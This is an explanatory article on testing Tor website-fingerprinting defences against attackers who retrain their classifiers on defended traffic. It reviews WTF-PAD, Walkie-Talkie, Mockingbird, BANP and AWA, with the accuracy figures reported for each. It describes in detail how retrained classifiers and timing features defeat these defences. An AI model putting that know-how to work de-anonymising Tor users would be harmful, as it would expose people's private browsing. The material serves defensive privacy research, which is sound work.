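# Testing defences against learned attackers when the attacker is retrained

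## What changes when the attacker is retrained

Many privacy and security tools alter data so that a machine-learning model guesses wrongly, for example about which website someone visited or whose voice is on a recording. Researchers usually measure such a defence by how much it lowers the model's accuracy. That drop depends greatly on whether the model was trained on defended data. A static attacker uses a model trained before the defence existed, or at least without defended data. A retrained attacker collects defended data and trains a new model on it. A defence can greatly lower a static attacker's accuracy but barely affect a retrained attacker's.

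The clearest place to study this is Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides who communicates with whom on the internet. Website fingerprinting means inferring from a Tor user's encrypted traffic which site they visited. Researchers have been proposing and breaking defences against it for well over a decade.

### What an eavesdropper on Tor can see

Traffic from a Tor user passes through three relays: an entry guard, a middle relay and an exit relay. The user's software wraps the data in layers of encryption, and each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where the data came from and where to send it next. The guard has the user's address and the exit relay has the website's, but no single relay has both (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*).

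In website fingerprinting, the attacker gets around this arrangement by watching the link between the user and the guard, or by running the guard. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) lists who could do this: someone sniffing the local network, a system administrator, the internet service provider, the operator of a larger network on the way to the guard, or the guard's operator. All of them can already identify the user, so they only need to find out which site the user is visiting. The usual threat model assumes that the attacker is local (they see only that link) and passive (they record packets but never alter, delay or drop them). *Lightening the Load* (2025) still uses this model.

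Encryption hides the content of packets but not their timing or direction. Packet size reveals little on Tor, because Tor cuts all data into cells of 512 bytes. The trace of one page load is therefore a list of pairs (t₁, d₁), (t₂, d₂) and so on, where t is a time and d is +1 for an outgoing packet and −1 for an incoming one. This is enough to tell pages apart, because a news front page full of images and scripts produces a different series of bursts from a page of plain text, and roughly the same series on every visit.

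Early attacks on Tor, which uses a fixed cell size, also showed that one failed attack proves little about a defence. Sirinam and Juarez recount that the first researchers to try website fingerprinting on Tor relied on the frequencies of packet lengths and identified only 3% of visits among 775 sites. In 2011, another group reached 55% on the same dataset by using new features.

To train a classifier, the attacker needs labelled traces, which they can produce themselves. They choose a set of sites to monitor, load each one many times through their own Tor client, record the traffic and label each trace with the site visited. Then they record the victim's traffic and run the classifier on it. Sirinam and Juarez did this for 95 sites with 1,000 traces each, and their convolutional neural network identified the correct site 98.3% of the time on undefended traffic. They assumed that the attacker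 can split the traffic into single page loads, which makes the task easier than it is in practice. The operator of a guard can separate traffic by circuit, but an eavesdropper on the link sees everything the user does over Tor mixed together in one encrypted connection.

According to *SoK*, a re-evaluation of nine Tor defences by Mathews, Holland and colleagues, a defence can change what the attacker records in three ways: by adding dummy packets, delaying real ones, or sending part of the traffic by another route. Dummy packets use extra bandwidth, and delays make the page load more slowly. Splitting the traffic does neither in theory, but an attacker who can collect all the streams can recombine them. No defence can remove real packets, because the page needs them. The browser can disguise only the outgoing traffic, so a relay has to disguise the incoming traffic. Mathews and colleagues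 favour the middle relay, which is the first on the route that does not know who the user is.

### Scoring an attack and a defence

In a closed world, the user visits only sites the attacker has trained on. The usual score is accuracy, the fraction of traces labelled correctly. With 95 equally popular sites, blind guessing scores about 1%.

In an open world, most visits go to sites the attacker has never trained on, so the attacker must first decide whether a visit is to a monitored site. Accuracy is a poor measure of this, because a classifier that never raises an alarm is right nearly all the time. Researchers instead use precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of visits to monitored sites that raise an alarm. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*, an older post, shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a classifier catches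 60% of visits to monitored sites and wrongly flags 0.5% of all others, and one visit in a thousand is to a monitored site. In a million visits, it raises 600 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Recall is 60%, but precision is only about 11%.

The closed world remains useful for testing a defence because it favours the attacker. Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019) argue in *Mockingbird* that holding up in this setting is enough to show that a defence works.

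The drawback of a defence is its overhead. Bandwidth overhead is the added traffic divided by the original traffic, so a defence that turns 1,000 packets into 1,600 has an overhead of 60%. Latency overhead is the added loading time divided by the original loading time.

### Two accuracies for the same defence

Let X be a trace, Y the site it came from, and D the defence, which takes a trace and returns an altered one, possibly with some randomness. We can then consider two accuracies.

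Static accuracy = the probability that f_old(D(X)) = Y

Retrained accuracy = the maximum, over all classifiers f, of the probability that f(D(X)) = Y

Static accuracy belongs to one particular model, f_old, which the attacker trained on undefended traces. Retrained accuracy is the best that any model could do after learning from defended traces. It can never be lower than static accuracy, since f_old is itself one of the classifiers in the maximum. It also has a simple form. The best possible classifier looks at a defended trace z and names the site most likely to have produced it, so that

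Retrained accuracy = Σ_z max_y P(Y = y and D(X) = z)

The old model has dropped out of this expression. All that matters is how far the defended traces of different sites overlap. (One minus this quantity is the Bayes error, which later work on Tor tries to estimate directly.)

In practice, researchers train a few attack models and report the best result. Apart from sampling noise, that result is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve. A high figure therefore proves that a defence is weak, but researchers may get a low one only because they haven't tried the right model yet.

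Retrained accuracy is the measure of protection whenever the attacker can obtain the defence and adapt to it after it is deployed. Both conditions hold on Tor. The software is open source, and *Tor Padding Specification* (Perry and Kadianakis) describes how Tor currently chooses its cover traffic. An attacker can install the same client as its users, switch the defence on and collect labelled traces as before. *Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) defines the attack this way, with a training set of traces that the attacker has already passed through D. Randomness in the defence does not prevent this, because the attacker can run the same procedure many times and learn how the results are distributed without knowing which random numbers the victim's client drew. Retraining is also little extra work, since websites change and an attacker has to collect fresh traces now and then anyway.

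Rahman and colleagues adapted a known method for computing adversarial perturbations (small changes to an input that make a particular model misclassify it) to add packets to Tor traces. This defence reduced the accuracy of the Deep Fingerprinting network from 98% to 3%. When they trained the network on perturbed traces, its accuracy reached 97%. They attributed the difference to the attacker's "advantage of going second". In most research on adversarial perturbations, the model's owner has finished training by the time the perturbed input arrives. Here the attacker owns the model and can wait to see the defence before training it.

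Static accuracy measures how well an attacker performs before noticing the defence. Any protection it shows is temporary and may help the victim little, because an attacker who stores the victim's traces can classify them later with a newer model.

A low accuracy score can also mislead because accuracy counts a near miss as a complete failure. A classifier that always ranked the right site second would score zero, even though it narrowed the choice to two. *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2017) found that the same low accuracy can accompany very different amounts of leaked information. *WFDefProxy* (2021), which describes a software framework for running defences on real Tor traffic, argues that the low accuracy of existing attacks is inadequate evidence of a defence's strength because attacks evolve so quickly.

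### Two sites and three defences

A toy example shows how the two accuracies can differ. Site A always sends 10 packets and site B always sends 20. The user visits each equally often, and the attacker sees only the total number of packets. Before any defence is applied, the attacker learns to guess A for fewer than 15 packets and B otherwise, which is always correct.

| Defence | Totals for A | Totals for B | Old rule | Best retrained rule | Average packets added |
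|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Add 10 to every trace | 20 | 30 | 50% | 100% | 10 |
| Add a random 0 to 10 | 10 to 20 | 20 to 30 | 72.7% | 95.5% | 5 |
| Pad every trace to 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% | 5 |

Adding 10 packets to every trace defeats the old rule. Every trace now has at least 20 packets, so the attacker always answers B and is right half the time, no better than chance. But the gap between A and B is unchanged, so an attacker who looks at a few defended traces moves the threshold from 15 to 25 and is back at 100%. The defence adds 10 packets to traces that averaged 15, an overhead of 67%, and gives the user no lasting protection.

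A defence can add noise in the form of a random number of packets, with each whole number from 0 to 10 equally likely. Under the old rule, a visit to A still looks like A if the draw is 4 or less, which happens 5 times in 11, and a visit to B always looks like B. The old rule's accuracy is therefore the average of 5/11 and 1, or 72.7%. For a retrained attacker, the only ambiguous total is 20, which A reaches when the draw is 10 and B when the draw is 0. Each of these draws has a probability of 1/11, and the attacker's guess is wrong half the time, so the error is 1/22 and the accuracy is 95.5%. The noise protects even less if the attacker knows that two traces came from the same site. Both totals must then be 20 to leave any doubt, and the error falls to 1/242, or 0.4%.

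Padding every trace to 20 packets makes the two sites identical, so no rule can beat 50% accuracy, however much data the attacker collects and however many visits they observe. This adds an average of 5 dummy packets per trace, the same as the random padding, but all of them go to A, making its traces as long as the other site's.

Static accuracy is misleading about how these defences rank as well as how much each one protects. By that measure, adding 10 packets is as good as padding to 20, and both beat the random padding. Against a retrained attacker, adding 10 packets is the worst of them.

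Making all sites look identical takes little extra traffic when there are only two small sites. With thousands of sites, some of them hundreds of times larger than others, padding everything to the size of the largest would add far too much traffic, so designers have to settle for traces that are less than identical. To be identical, traces must also match in everything the attacker can observe. If the ten dummy packets for site A left at unusually even intervals, the totals would be equal, but the attacker could still identify A from the timing.

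### How far the attacker adapts

Nobody can try every classifier, so in practice researchers approach the maximum by testing attackers that adapt more and more.

1. *No adaptation.* The attacker keeps the old model. This gives static accuracy.

2. *The same model, retrained on defended traces.* This step alone took the Deep Fingerprinting network from 3% to 97% in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

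3. *A new architecture or new features.* A defence may hide the order of packets and leave their timing exposed. Cui and colleagues describe an attack called WFCAT, which feeds a network with histograms of the gaps between packets. It exceeded 59% accuracy against a defence named Surakav, well ahead of two earlier attacks. Results on ordinary traffic are a poor guide to which model will do best here: the network in *Local Order Matters* (2026) has a lead of only 1.8 percentage points on undefended traffic, and its advantage is specific to the defended kind.

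4. *More defended copies of each trace.* Against a randomised defence, the attacker can run the defence many times on the same original trace, so that the model learns which parts of the pattern survive. Mathews and colleagues did this with simulated splitting of traffic over several routes. With 16 copies per trace, accuracy rose from 22% to 41%. They could not make such copies from traces recorded on the real network, and there the attack did far worse.

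5. *An attack built for this defence.* DynaFlow sends packets in a fixed pattern and gives away little besides its changes of speed and the length of the trace. Mathews and colleagues therefore cut each trace into slices of 25 cells, computed the average gap between packets in each slice and trained a network on those averages alone. Accuracy reached 38%, where their earlier attempt with handcrafted features had managed 18% on the same data.

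Adaptive evaluation means choosing the attack after the defence is fixed, and with knowledge of it. Some designers now test their own defences this way. *TrapFlow* (2024) includes attacks aimed at its proposed defence, including one that uses a small amount of clean data to correct a model that the defence has misled. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), on disguising the traffic of internet-connected devices, defines five attackers. Its main test uses one that trains from scratch on both clean traffic and the output of the defence it will face. Another starts from a model of clean traffic and updates it gradually as defended traffic comes in, which is probably closer to what an eavesdropper with a working system would do.

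## The padding defences WTF-PAD and Walkie-Talkie

An attacker who retrains an old model on defended traffic may still perform poorly, because the model relies on patterns that the defence disturbs and ignores others that survive. This happened with two Tor defences, WTF-PAD (2015) and Walkie-Talkie (2017). Both withstood the attacks of their day and added much less overhead than defences such as Tamaraw, which send packets at a fixed rate. Later attacks exceeded 90% accuracy against each, although for Walkie-Talkie only on partly simulated traffic.

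### How WTF-PAD fills gaps

Long pauses between packets help an attacker recognise a page. Juarez, Imani and colleagues (2015), in *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense*, designed WTF-PAD to fill these pauses with dummy packets without delaying real ones. They based it on adaptive padding, an older defence against attackers who compare the timing of traffic at both ends of a connection.

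The user's computer and a cooperating relay each run the same procedure on the packets they send:

1. The software stays idle until a real packet arrives for sending. It sends the packet and enters burst mode.
2. In burst mode, it draws a random waiting time and starts a timer. These times are typical of the pause between two bursts, a burst here being a run of packets in quick succession. If another real packet arrives before the timer runs out, the software sends it at once and draws a new time.
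3. If the timer runs out first, the pause is unusually long. The software sends a dummy packet and switches to gap mode.
4. In gap mode, it draws much shorter times, typical of packets within a burst, and sends a dummy whenever one runs out. The result resembles a burst of real data.
5. The fake burst ends when a real packet arrives or when the software draws "infinity", which means that it should send no more dummies for now. It then returns to burst mode. If it draws infinity there too, it goes idle.

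The waiting times come from two histograms, one for each mode. Each bin holds tokens, and the chance of drawing from a bin is its share of all the tokens. With 300 ordinary tokens and 34 for infinity, for example, the software has about a 10% chance of drawing infinity. When a real packet comes before the timer expires, the software puts the drawn token back and removes one from the bin for the actual delay. This keeps the combined timing of real and dummy packets close to that of ordinary web traffic.

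Juarez and colleagues tested WTF-PAD on 100 home pages with 40 visits each. The leading attack at the time was k-NN, which compares a trace with the most similar training traces, using a weighted distance over more than 4,000 hand-made features. WTF-PAD reduced its accuracy from 91% to 20%, with less than 60% bandwidth overhead and no added delay. They also compared four attacks at one setting with 54% overhead. k-NN, the best attack on undefended traffic, scored 17%, while VNG++ scored highest at 26%.

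They never say outright that they trained k-NN on defended traces, but they very probably did, because they describe tenfold cross-validation on the protected data, in which the classifier trains on nine tenths of the traces and labels the rest. In a later test that supports this reading, Sirinam and Juarez explicitly trained k-NN on WTF-PAD traces and measured 16.0% accuracy, so the attack's low accuracy was not due to training only on undefended traces.

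### Deep Fingerprinting

The same test included Deep Fingerprinting, the convolutional network that had reached 98.3% on undefended traffic. Its input is the directions of the first 5,000 packets (+1 or −1), without their times. Shorter traces get zeros at the end.

The network has four blocks, each with two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters along its input and records how strongly each stretch matches each filter. Each filter covers eight positions, and the number of filters per layer doubles with each block, from 32 in the first to 256 in the fourth. At the end of each block, a pooling layer keeps only the strongest match in each neighbourhood, which shortens the output and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. Early layers can respond to short runs of packets, and later layers to combinations of those runs. Two fully connected layers of 512 units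 each combine the results, and an output layer gives each of the 95 sites a probability.

Two details adapt this design to traffic. The first block uses an activation function that preserves negative values. The more common function sets them to zero, which could discard information about incoming packets. The network also drops a random selection of units at each training step so that it cannot simply memorise its 1,000 traces per site.

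Sirinam and Juarez trained Deep Fingerprinting and five earlier attacks on defended versions of their traces, with these results:

| Attack | Features | Undefended | WTF-PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | Hand-made | 95.0% | 16.0% |
| CUMUL | Hand-made | 97.3% | 60.3% |
| k-FP | Hand-made | 95.5% | 69.0% |
| SDAE | Learned | 92.3% | 36.9% |
| AWF | Learned | 94.9% | 60.8% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | Learned | 98.3% | 90.7% |

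The six attacks lie within 6 points of each other on undefended traffic but spread over 75 points on WTF-PAD, even though all six were trained for it. WTF-PAD also used more padding than in 2015, with an overhead of 64%.

Sirinam and Juarez attribute the network's success to the randomness of the padding, which breaks up some patterns in a trace and leaves others nearly intact. A convolutional network can find an intact pattern wherever it occurs in the trace. k-NN combines packet counts, packet order and burst counts into one distance. Fake bursts change all of these, which probably increases the distance between two visits to the same site.

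Learned features are only part of the explanation, though, because k-FP, which uses hand-made features, beat two of the three networks, including AWF, a shallower convolutional network. The amount of data probably mattered too. The designers of k-FP had reached only 30% against their own version of adaptive padding, and Sirinam and Juarez think that using more traces per site helped them raise this to 69%. But k-NN, the leading attack of 2015, scored about the same with 1,000 traces per site as with 40, so collecting more data for it would not have exposed the weakness.

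The open-world results changed as much. Juarez and colleagues had reported 1% precision for k-NN against WTF-PAD. In a test with 20,000 unmonitored sites, Deep Fingerprinting reached 96% precision and detected 68% of visits to monitored sites.

### Making two sites look the same

Walkie-Talkie has a stronger basis than random padding. Wang and Goldberg (2017), in *Walkie-Talkie*, set out to make the traces of two sites identical.

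Walkie-Talkie first changes how the browser loads a page. Normally a browser sends new requests while earlier responses are still arriving, so packets in both directions mix. Under the defence, it waits until the servers have answered all its current requests before sending the next batch. A page load then becomes alternating bursts, where a burst now means consecutive packets in the same direction. Apart from the timing, a list of burst sizes describes the page load completely.

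The defence then pairs a sensitive site with a non-sensitive one and pads each burst to the larger of the two sizes. Suppose site A produces bursts of 3 packets out, 40 in, 2 out and 15 in, and site B produces 2 out, 55 in, 4 out and 10 in. A visit to either becomes 3 out, 55 in, 4 out and 15 in. That adds 17 dummy packets to A's 60 packets and 6 to B's 71. If one site has more bursts, the other gets extra bursts made entirely of dummies. Wang and Goldberg measured an average bandwidth overhead of 31% and a time overhead of 34%.

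If the user visits both sites equally often, an attacker who sees only the padded burst sizes can guess the right site at most 50% of the time. But if nine out of ten visits to the pair go to A, an attacker who always guesses A is right 90% of the time. Wang and Goldberg used estimates of real page popularity and found that an attacker willing to identify only a quarter of the visits to sensitive pages could reach a precision of up to 90%.

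The pairing must also be symmetric: if site B is the decoy for site A, then A must be the decoy for B. Sirinam and Juarez tried a simpler version in which the client picks a random decoy for each visit. Deep Fingerprinting reached 87.2% against this version, because the real site's pattern stays in every trace while the decoys vary.

With symmetric pairs, the network scored 49.7%, almost exactly the cap. Its top-2 accuracy, the share of traces for which the correct site was among its two most probable choices, was 98.4%. It almost always found the right pair and then guessed between the two sites. An attacker who knows something else about the user may be able to do better than guess. If one site is in German and the other in Korean, knowing the user's language may be enough to identify the site. Picking one of 100 equally likely sites takes 6.6 bits of information, and an attacker who has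 narrowed them to two already has 5.6. Rahman and colleagues also measured top-2 accuracy against Mockingbird, their perturbation-based defence, which held it to at most 72%.

### What packet timing adds

The 49.7% came from a network whose only input was packet directions, which Walkie-Talkie had made identical. Let R be the sequence of directions in a defended trace and T the times of its packets. Perfect padding ensures that P(A | R) = P(B | R) = ½ for the two sites A and B, but P(A | R, T) can still be close to 0 or 1 if their packets arrive with different timing.

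Wang and Goldberg claim that no website fingerprinting attack can defeat their defence, even one that uses the time between packets. Their argument requires traces to have identical packet times as well as directions, but the basic version of Walkie-Talkie does not control when incoming packets arrive. They acknowledge that this could leak information but argue that the leak is of no practical use. In their tests, k-NN gained almost nothing from timing, and guessing the most likely of 100 pages from a single gap between packets was right at most 2% of the time. These tests provide little evidence about a model that learns from the timing of a whole trace. Wang and Goldberg also offer a version that sends incoming packets at a fixed rate, which closes the leak but raises the bandwidth overhead to 50% and the time overhead to 66%.

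In *Tik-Tok*, Rahman, Sirinam and colleagues (2019) tested whole-trace timing with a small change to Deep Fingerprinting. They multiplied each packet's direction by its time, so that an incoming packet 0.4 seconds into the trace became −0.4 instead of −1. They kept the network's design and retrained the network on the new input. Accuracy on undefended traffic stayed at 98.4%. Against WTF-PAD it rose from 91.0% to 93.5%, and against simulated Walkie-Talkie from 47.6% to 97.0%.

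Even hand-made features could exceed the cap once they included timing, so what the attacker measured mattered more here than whether the features were learned. Rahman and colleagues computed eight measures of the timing of bursts, such as the median time of the packets in each one, and turned them into histograms. The same network, trained on these histograms alone, reached 80.8% against simulated Walkie-Talkie.

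WTF-PAD has a similar weakness because it sends real packets without delay, which leaves their timing unchanged. Rahman and colleagues estimated how much information timing features reveal about the site. Features based on packets per second leaked 6.56 bits with or without WTF-PAD, almost all of the 6.57 bits needed to identify one of 95 equally likely sites. These high figures assume that the attacker's training data resembles the victim's connection. When the researchers trained on faster Tor circuits and tested on the slowest tenth, accuracy against WTF-PAD fell to 71.1%.

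The 97.0% accuracy against Walkie-Talkie needs more caution because the padding was simulated. The browser traffic in that dataset was real, but a program added the dummy packets afterwards, at times that Rahman and colleagues call essentially arbitrary. The neural network may have learned to recognise these dummies, and a real implementation need not produce dummies like them. The result shows that the 50% cap does not extend to attacks that use timing, but not how much information a deployed version would leak through timing. Mathews and colleagues nevertheless list 97.0% as the best known accuracy against Walkie-Talkie in their comparison of defences.

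### Walkie-Talkie on the live network

To get realistic timing, Rahman and colleagues implemented Walkie-Talkie and ran it over Tor, padding the traffic between the client and an entry relay they controlled. They paired 100 sensitive sites with 10,000 others and changed the pairs from visit to visit, because an attacker would not know which pairs a particular user had. They used the attack to detect visits to sensitive sites and identify which site was visited. With perfect padding, its accuracy should have been at most 50%.

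The attack averaged 73.2% with directions alone and 73.3% with times added, so timing no longer helped, but the directions now leaked information. The standard deviation between training runs was about 12 points, so the defence still made the attack unreliable.

Both changes came from the practical problems of padding live traffic. A relay cannot know in advance how many packets a burst will contain, so the prototype held packets back until the burst seemed complete and then released them together with the dummies. This removed most of the timing differences that the simulation had left. The prototype treated a burst as complete after 300 milliseconds of silence. A shorter wait would have split more bursts, and a longer one would have slowed the page further.

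The leak in directions arose because web pages change between visits. If the stored pattern calls for 55 packets and the page now needs 60, the defence cannot drop the extra five, and the burst no longer matches its partner. Bursts that the prototype split by mistake caused further mismatches. Wang and Goldberg's design also does not specify when to send bursts of only dummies. The prototype put them at the end, where an attacker who recognises one can cut off everything after the last real burst.

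Packet overhead averaged 2.21 times the original traffic and time overhead averaged 10.13 times the original loading time, far above the 31% and 34% in the original evaluation. Rahman and colleagues expected pairing sites of similar size and shortening the wait to reduce both.

Choosing the pairs is also difficult. The client needs an up-to-date traffic pattern for every site that its user might visit, and users differ over which sites are sensitive. Each pair must stay fixed, because a site that appears with a new decoy on every visit soon becomes easy to identify. But storing the pairs may leave a record of the user's browsing on their computer.

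## Adversarial perturbation of traffic

WTF-PAD and Walkie-Talkie hide patterns in the traffic, while other defences compute the padding most likely to fool the attacker's classifier. The idea comes from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. Rahman and colleagues thought this approach would suit Tor because such changes reliably fool a trained network and are small enough to need little padding. A change computed against one network also tends to fool others, so the defender does not need to know which network the attacker uses.

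On Tor, though, the attacker trains after seeing the defence, whereas with images the party making the perturbation usually moves last. They can study a protected classifier and design a perturbation around the protection, and almost no protection has held up against this. The Tor attacker's retraining on correctly labelled, perturbed traces is known as adversarial training. Owners of image classifiers use adversarial training too, but it helps them less, because they can't know which perturbation method they will face. An eavesdropper on Tor knows the method. (Fawkes and LowKey, which alter photographs to mislead face recognition, have the same problem as the Tor defences.)

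### A perturbation from image recognition

The perturbation that took Deep Fingerprinting from 98% to 3%, only for retraining to bring it back to 97%, uses a method that Carlini and Wagner developed for images. Let x be the burst sizes of a trace, y the true site, and F(x)_i the score that a network F gives to site i. The method looks for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · [F(x+δ)_y − max_{i≠y} F(x+δ)_i]

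The first term keeps the change small. The bracket is positive while the network scores the true site highest and negative once another site scores higher. The constant c sets how much padding the method will add to fool the network.

Rahman and colleagues computed the perturbations against a small network with three convolutional layers. They then tested that network and two established attacks on traffic from 83 sites, with 62% bandwidth overhead:

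| Attack | Undefended | Perturbed, static attacker | Perturbed, retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 92% | 2% | 91% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 98% | 3% | 97% |
| CUMUL | 92% | 31% | 91% |

The perturbation looks excellent against static attackers, even networks it was not computed for. But once the attackers were retrained, adding 62% more traffic lowered their accuracy by only one percentage point. CUMUL, an older attack with hand-made features, recovered as fully as the neural networks did, so an attacker does not need a powerful model to overcome this defence.

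The formula helps explain this because it measures success by the output of one fixed network and does nothing to make the traces of different sites overlap. Such overlap is what limits a retrained attacker. The padding also comes from that network's gradient, so visits to the same site probably receive similar padding. A new network can then learn the padded version as the site's pattern.

### How Mockingbird chooses its padding

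Rahman and colleagues designed Mockingbird to be less predictable. It also uses a trained network, which they call the detector, but only to decide when to stop. For each trace, the software works as follows:

1. It picks a random pool of traces from other sites and takes the one nearest to the real trace as its target. "Nearest" means the smallest Euclidean distance between the two lists of burst sizes.
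2. It enlarges every burst that is smaller than the corresponding burst in the target, by an amount proportional to the gap. It leaves the other bursts alone, because it can't remove real packets.
3. It shows the altered trace to the detector. If the detector names a different site and gives the true one a probability below 1%, the software stops. The detector need not name the target's site.
4. If the trace has barely changed for ten steps and the detector still recognises it, the software draws a new pool and a new target. It continues from the altered trace and keeps the padding already added.
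5. It gives up after 500 steps.

Suppose a trace has bursts of 3, 40, 2 and 15 packets, and the target has 5, 30, 6 and 20. Mockingbird can enlarge the first, third and fourth bursts but can't shrink the second, so the closest it can get is 5, 40, 6 and 20. If the detector still recognises the site, Mockingbird starts from this padded trace and moves it towards another target. The finished trace may therefore resemble several sites slightly, and the next visit to the same page will probably produce a different one.

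Rahman and colleagues tested whether the random targets alone were enough. They kept the targets but used Carlini and Wagner's method to move traces towards them. Deep Fingerprinting then reached 65% accuracy at 70% overhead, at least 24 points more than against Mockingbird on the same kind of traffic. They think following the network's gradient makes traces more predictable than moving straight towards a random target does.

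Mockingbird's random targets push traces from one site towards those of many others, which creates some of the overlap that the Carlini-Wagner traces lack. But Mockingbird doesn't measure that overlap. Its detector has trained only on undefended traces, so in effect Mockingbird stops adding padding once it has fooled a static attacker.

### Mockingbird against retrained attackers

Rahman and colleagues trained every attack on Mockingbird's output. The detector was AWF, a shallower convolutional network that Deep Fingerprinting outperformed. The attackers used stronger models, including Var-CNN, which adapts a deep network design from image recognition and reached 98% accuracy on undefended traffic.

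The tests drew targets either from the monitored sites, which the detector had trained on, or from sites outside its training data. They used either ordinary traffic or half-duplex traffic, the alternating kind that Walkie-Talkie produces.

| Targets | Traffic | Bandwidth overhead | Deep Fingerprinting | Var-CNN | Highest top-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored sites | Ordinary | 58% | 42% | 35% | 56% |
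| Monitored sites | Half-duplex | 62% | 41% | 33% | 57% |
| Other sites | Ordinary | 58% | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Other sites | Half-duplex | 70% | 38% | 30% | 54% |

The Mockingbird paper's abstract gives an attack accuracy of 42–58%, which matches Deep Fingerprinting's results on ordinary traffic. Var-CNN reached 62% in the same results, and Mathews and colleagues, who did not run Mockingbird themselves, use that figure as the best known accuracy in their comparison of defences. Rahman and colleagues consider targets from other sites better suited to an overall assessment, so 62% accuracy at 58% overhead is a fairer summary than the abstract's range. Var-CNN was the weaker attack in the other three settings, which shows why testing with one retrained model isn't enough.

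These results are still much better than those for the Carlini-Wagner traces. They also compare well with WTF-PAD, which had 64% overhead and against which Var-CNN reached 90% accuracy on the same dataset. Var-CNN reached only 44% against Walkie-Talkie, but the best top-2 accuracy against that defence was 97%.

Repeated visits weaken Mockingbird. Rahman and colleagues considered an attacker who knows that a user returns to the same site every day. For each visit, the attacker lists the ten sites that Deep Fingerprinting ranks highest, then keeps only the sites that appear in every list. On ordinary traffic with targets from other sites, five visits left only the right site in 36% of cases. The right site had dropped out in another 20%. In the remaining 44%, the attacker had an average of 2.6 candidates, including the right one. Randomness that hides the site on one visit can help the attacker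 over several, because the wrong candidates change while the right one tends to stay.

The tests gave the attacker less information than a real one would have. The neural networks saw only packet directions, and the simulation could not produce accurate packet times, so the tests did not measure how much Mockingbird leaks through timing. For ordinary traffic, each site had 259 defended traces, and the attacker had to set some of them aside for validation and testing. A real attacker could run Mockingbird many times on each trace and see far more of the possible targets. A retrained attacker's true accuracy against Mockingbird could therefore be well above 62%.

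Mockingbird is also hard to use. It needs a recent record of the page's bursts before the visit begins, and it has to pad live bursts to the computed sizes, which caused long delays in the Walkie-Talkie prototype. Computing one trace took about half a second for most sites and up to three seconds for some, on hardware that most users don't have.

### BANP: padding computed in advance

In 2021, Nasr and colleagues proposed Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations (BANP), which does not require the trace in advance. It trains generators, neural networks that turn random noise into perturbations of packet sizes, times and directions. The software can then apply these perturbations to any page's traffic as the page loads.

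According to Mathews and colleagues, the BANP paper reports that Var-CNN's accuracy was 16% with only 2% bandwidth overhead, and at most 1% with 66% overhead.

Mathews and colleagues repeated the procedure on 95 sites and then added one step:

1. They trained Var-CNN on undefended traces.
2. They trained the BANP generator to fool that network.
3. They applied the generator to the traces and confirmed that the old network did badly on them.
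4. They trained a new model on the perturbed traces.

The new model reached 89.6% accuracy against BANP, compared with 95.1% for the best attack on undefended traffic. BANP lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and added 20% bandwidth overhead and 411% time overhead. Some of the added time comes after the page has finished loading, but much of it delays real packets. At Tor Browser's two stricter security settings, which block some or most scripts, accuracy was slightly higher, at 90.1% and 93.1%. In the open world, the attack detected 99% of visits to monitored sites with 99% precision.

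The attacker in this test used the same generator as the user, or a very similar one. Mathews and colleagues justify this by arguing that every client needs the generator, so an attacker can take it from their own copy of the software.

Sadeghzadeh, Tajali and Jalili (2020), in *AWA*, criticise how Nasr and colleagues tested BANP. The tests included an attacker who knew about the defence, but that attacker's training traces came from a different procedure than the user's. They say the same about the burst-padding defence DFD. On Tor, a defender can't choose which version of the software an attacker will run, so attacker and user must get their traces in the same way. A test that retrains the attacker on traces produced differently from the user's can therefore still give a result close to static accuracy.

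BANP's design probably makes it easy for the attacker to recover by retraining. Its generator doesn't take the trace as input, so it draws padding from the same distribution for every site, much as the two-site toy defence added 10 packets to every trace. This moves all the traces away from what the old model learned, but does little to make traces from different sites more alike.

### AWA and secret perturbations

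One answer is to make sure the attacker and the user run different versions of the defence. Adversarial Website Adaptation (AWA) trains many versions, and each user picks one and keeps the choice secret.

AWA builds a version by pairing the sites at random. Each site gets its own generator, which sets how many dummy packets to add to each burst. For each pair, a discriminator network is trained to tell the two sites' padded traces apart, while the generators are trained to pad the traces so that it can't. The generators are also trained to make a classifier trained on undefended traffic misclassify the padded traces, and they are penalised for using too much bandwidth.

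Because of that penalty, paired sites never become fully alike. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the user's version can train on its output and identify sites accurately. They therefore keep every random element of the training secret: the pairing, the networks' starting values, the order of the training data, and the noise. They compare these secrets to a cryptographic key, which stays secret even when the encryption method is public, though they note that the two work very differently.

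AWA was tested against attackers who trained on one wrong version of the defence and attackers who trained on several. One design of AWA applies padding without seeing the trace, and the other needs the whole trace first.

| Design | Trained on one wrong version | Overhead | Trained on several versions | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace not needed | 19.5% | 22% | 49.1% | 63% |
| Whole trace needed | 31.9% | 26% | 25.9% | 64% |

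The two accuracies in each row are not directly comparable because Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used much more padding against the stronger attacker. The stronger attacker still identified almost half of the visits protected by the design that could work on live traffic.

To see how to read such results, suppose site A again sends 10 packets and site B sends 20. One version of a defence pads A to 20 packets and B to 30. Another pads A to 30 and leaves B at 20. If the user has one version and the attacker trains on the other, the attacker is wrong every time. An attacker who knows which version the user has is always right. An attacker who trains on both versions is right half the time, because either site is equally likely to produce 20 or 30 packets.

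The last figure measures what the secret is worth. With the versions written as D_k and the chance of a user having version k as P(k), the best accuracy without knowing the version is

Σ_z max_y Σ_k P(k) · P(Y = y and D_k(X) = z)

This is the earlier formula for retrained accuracy, with the secret treated as one more random choice inside the defence. An attacker trained on a single wrong version is effectively a static attacker, because their model was not trained on the user's kind of traffic. AWA's 19.5% is therefore much less informative than its 49.1%. Anyone can run the training program many times, so only computing time limits the number of versions the attacker can learn from.

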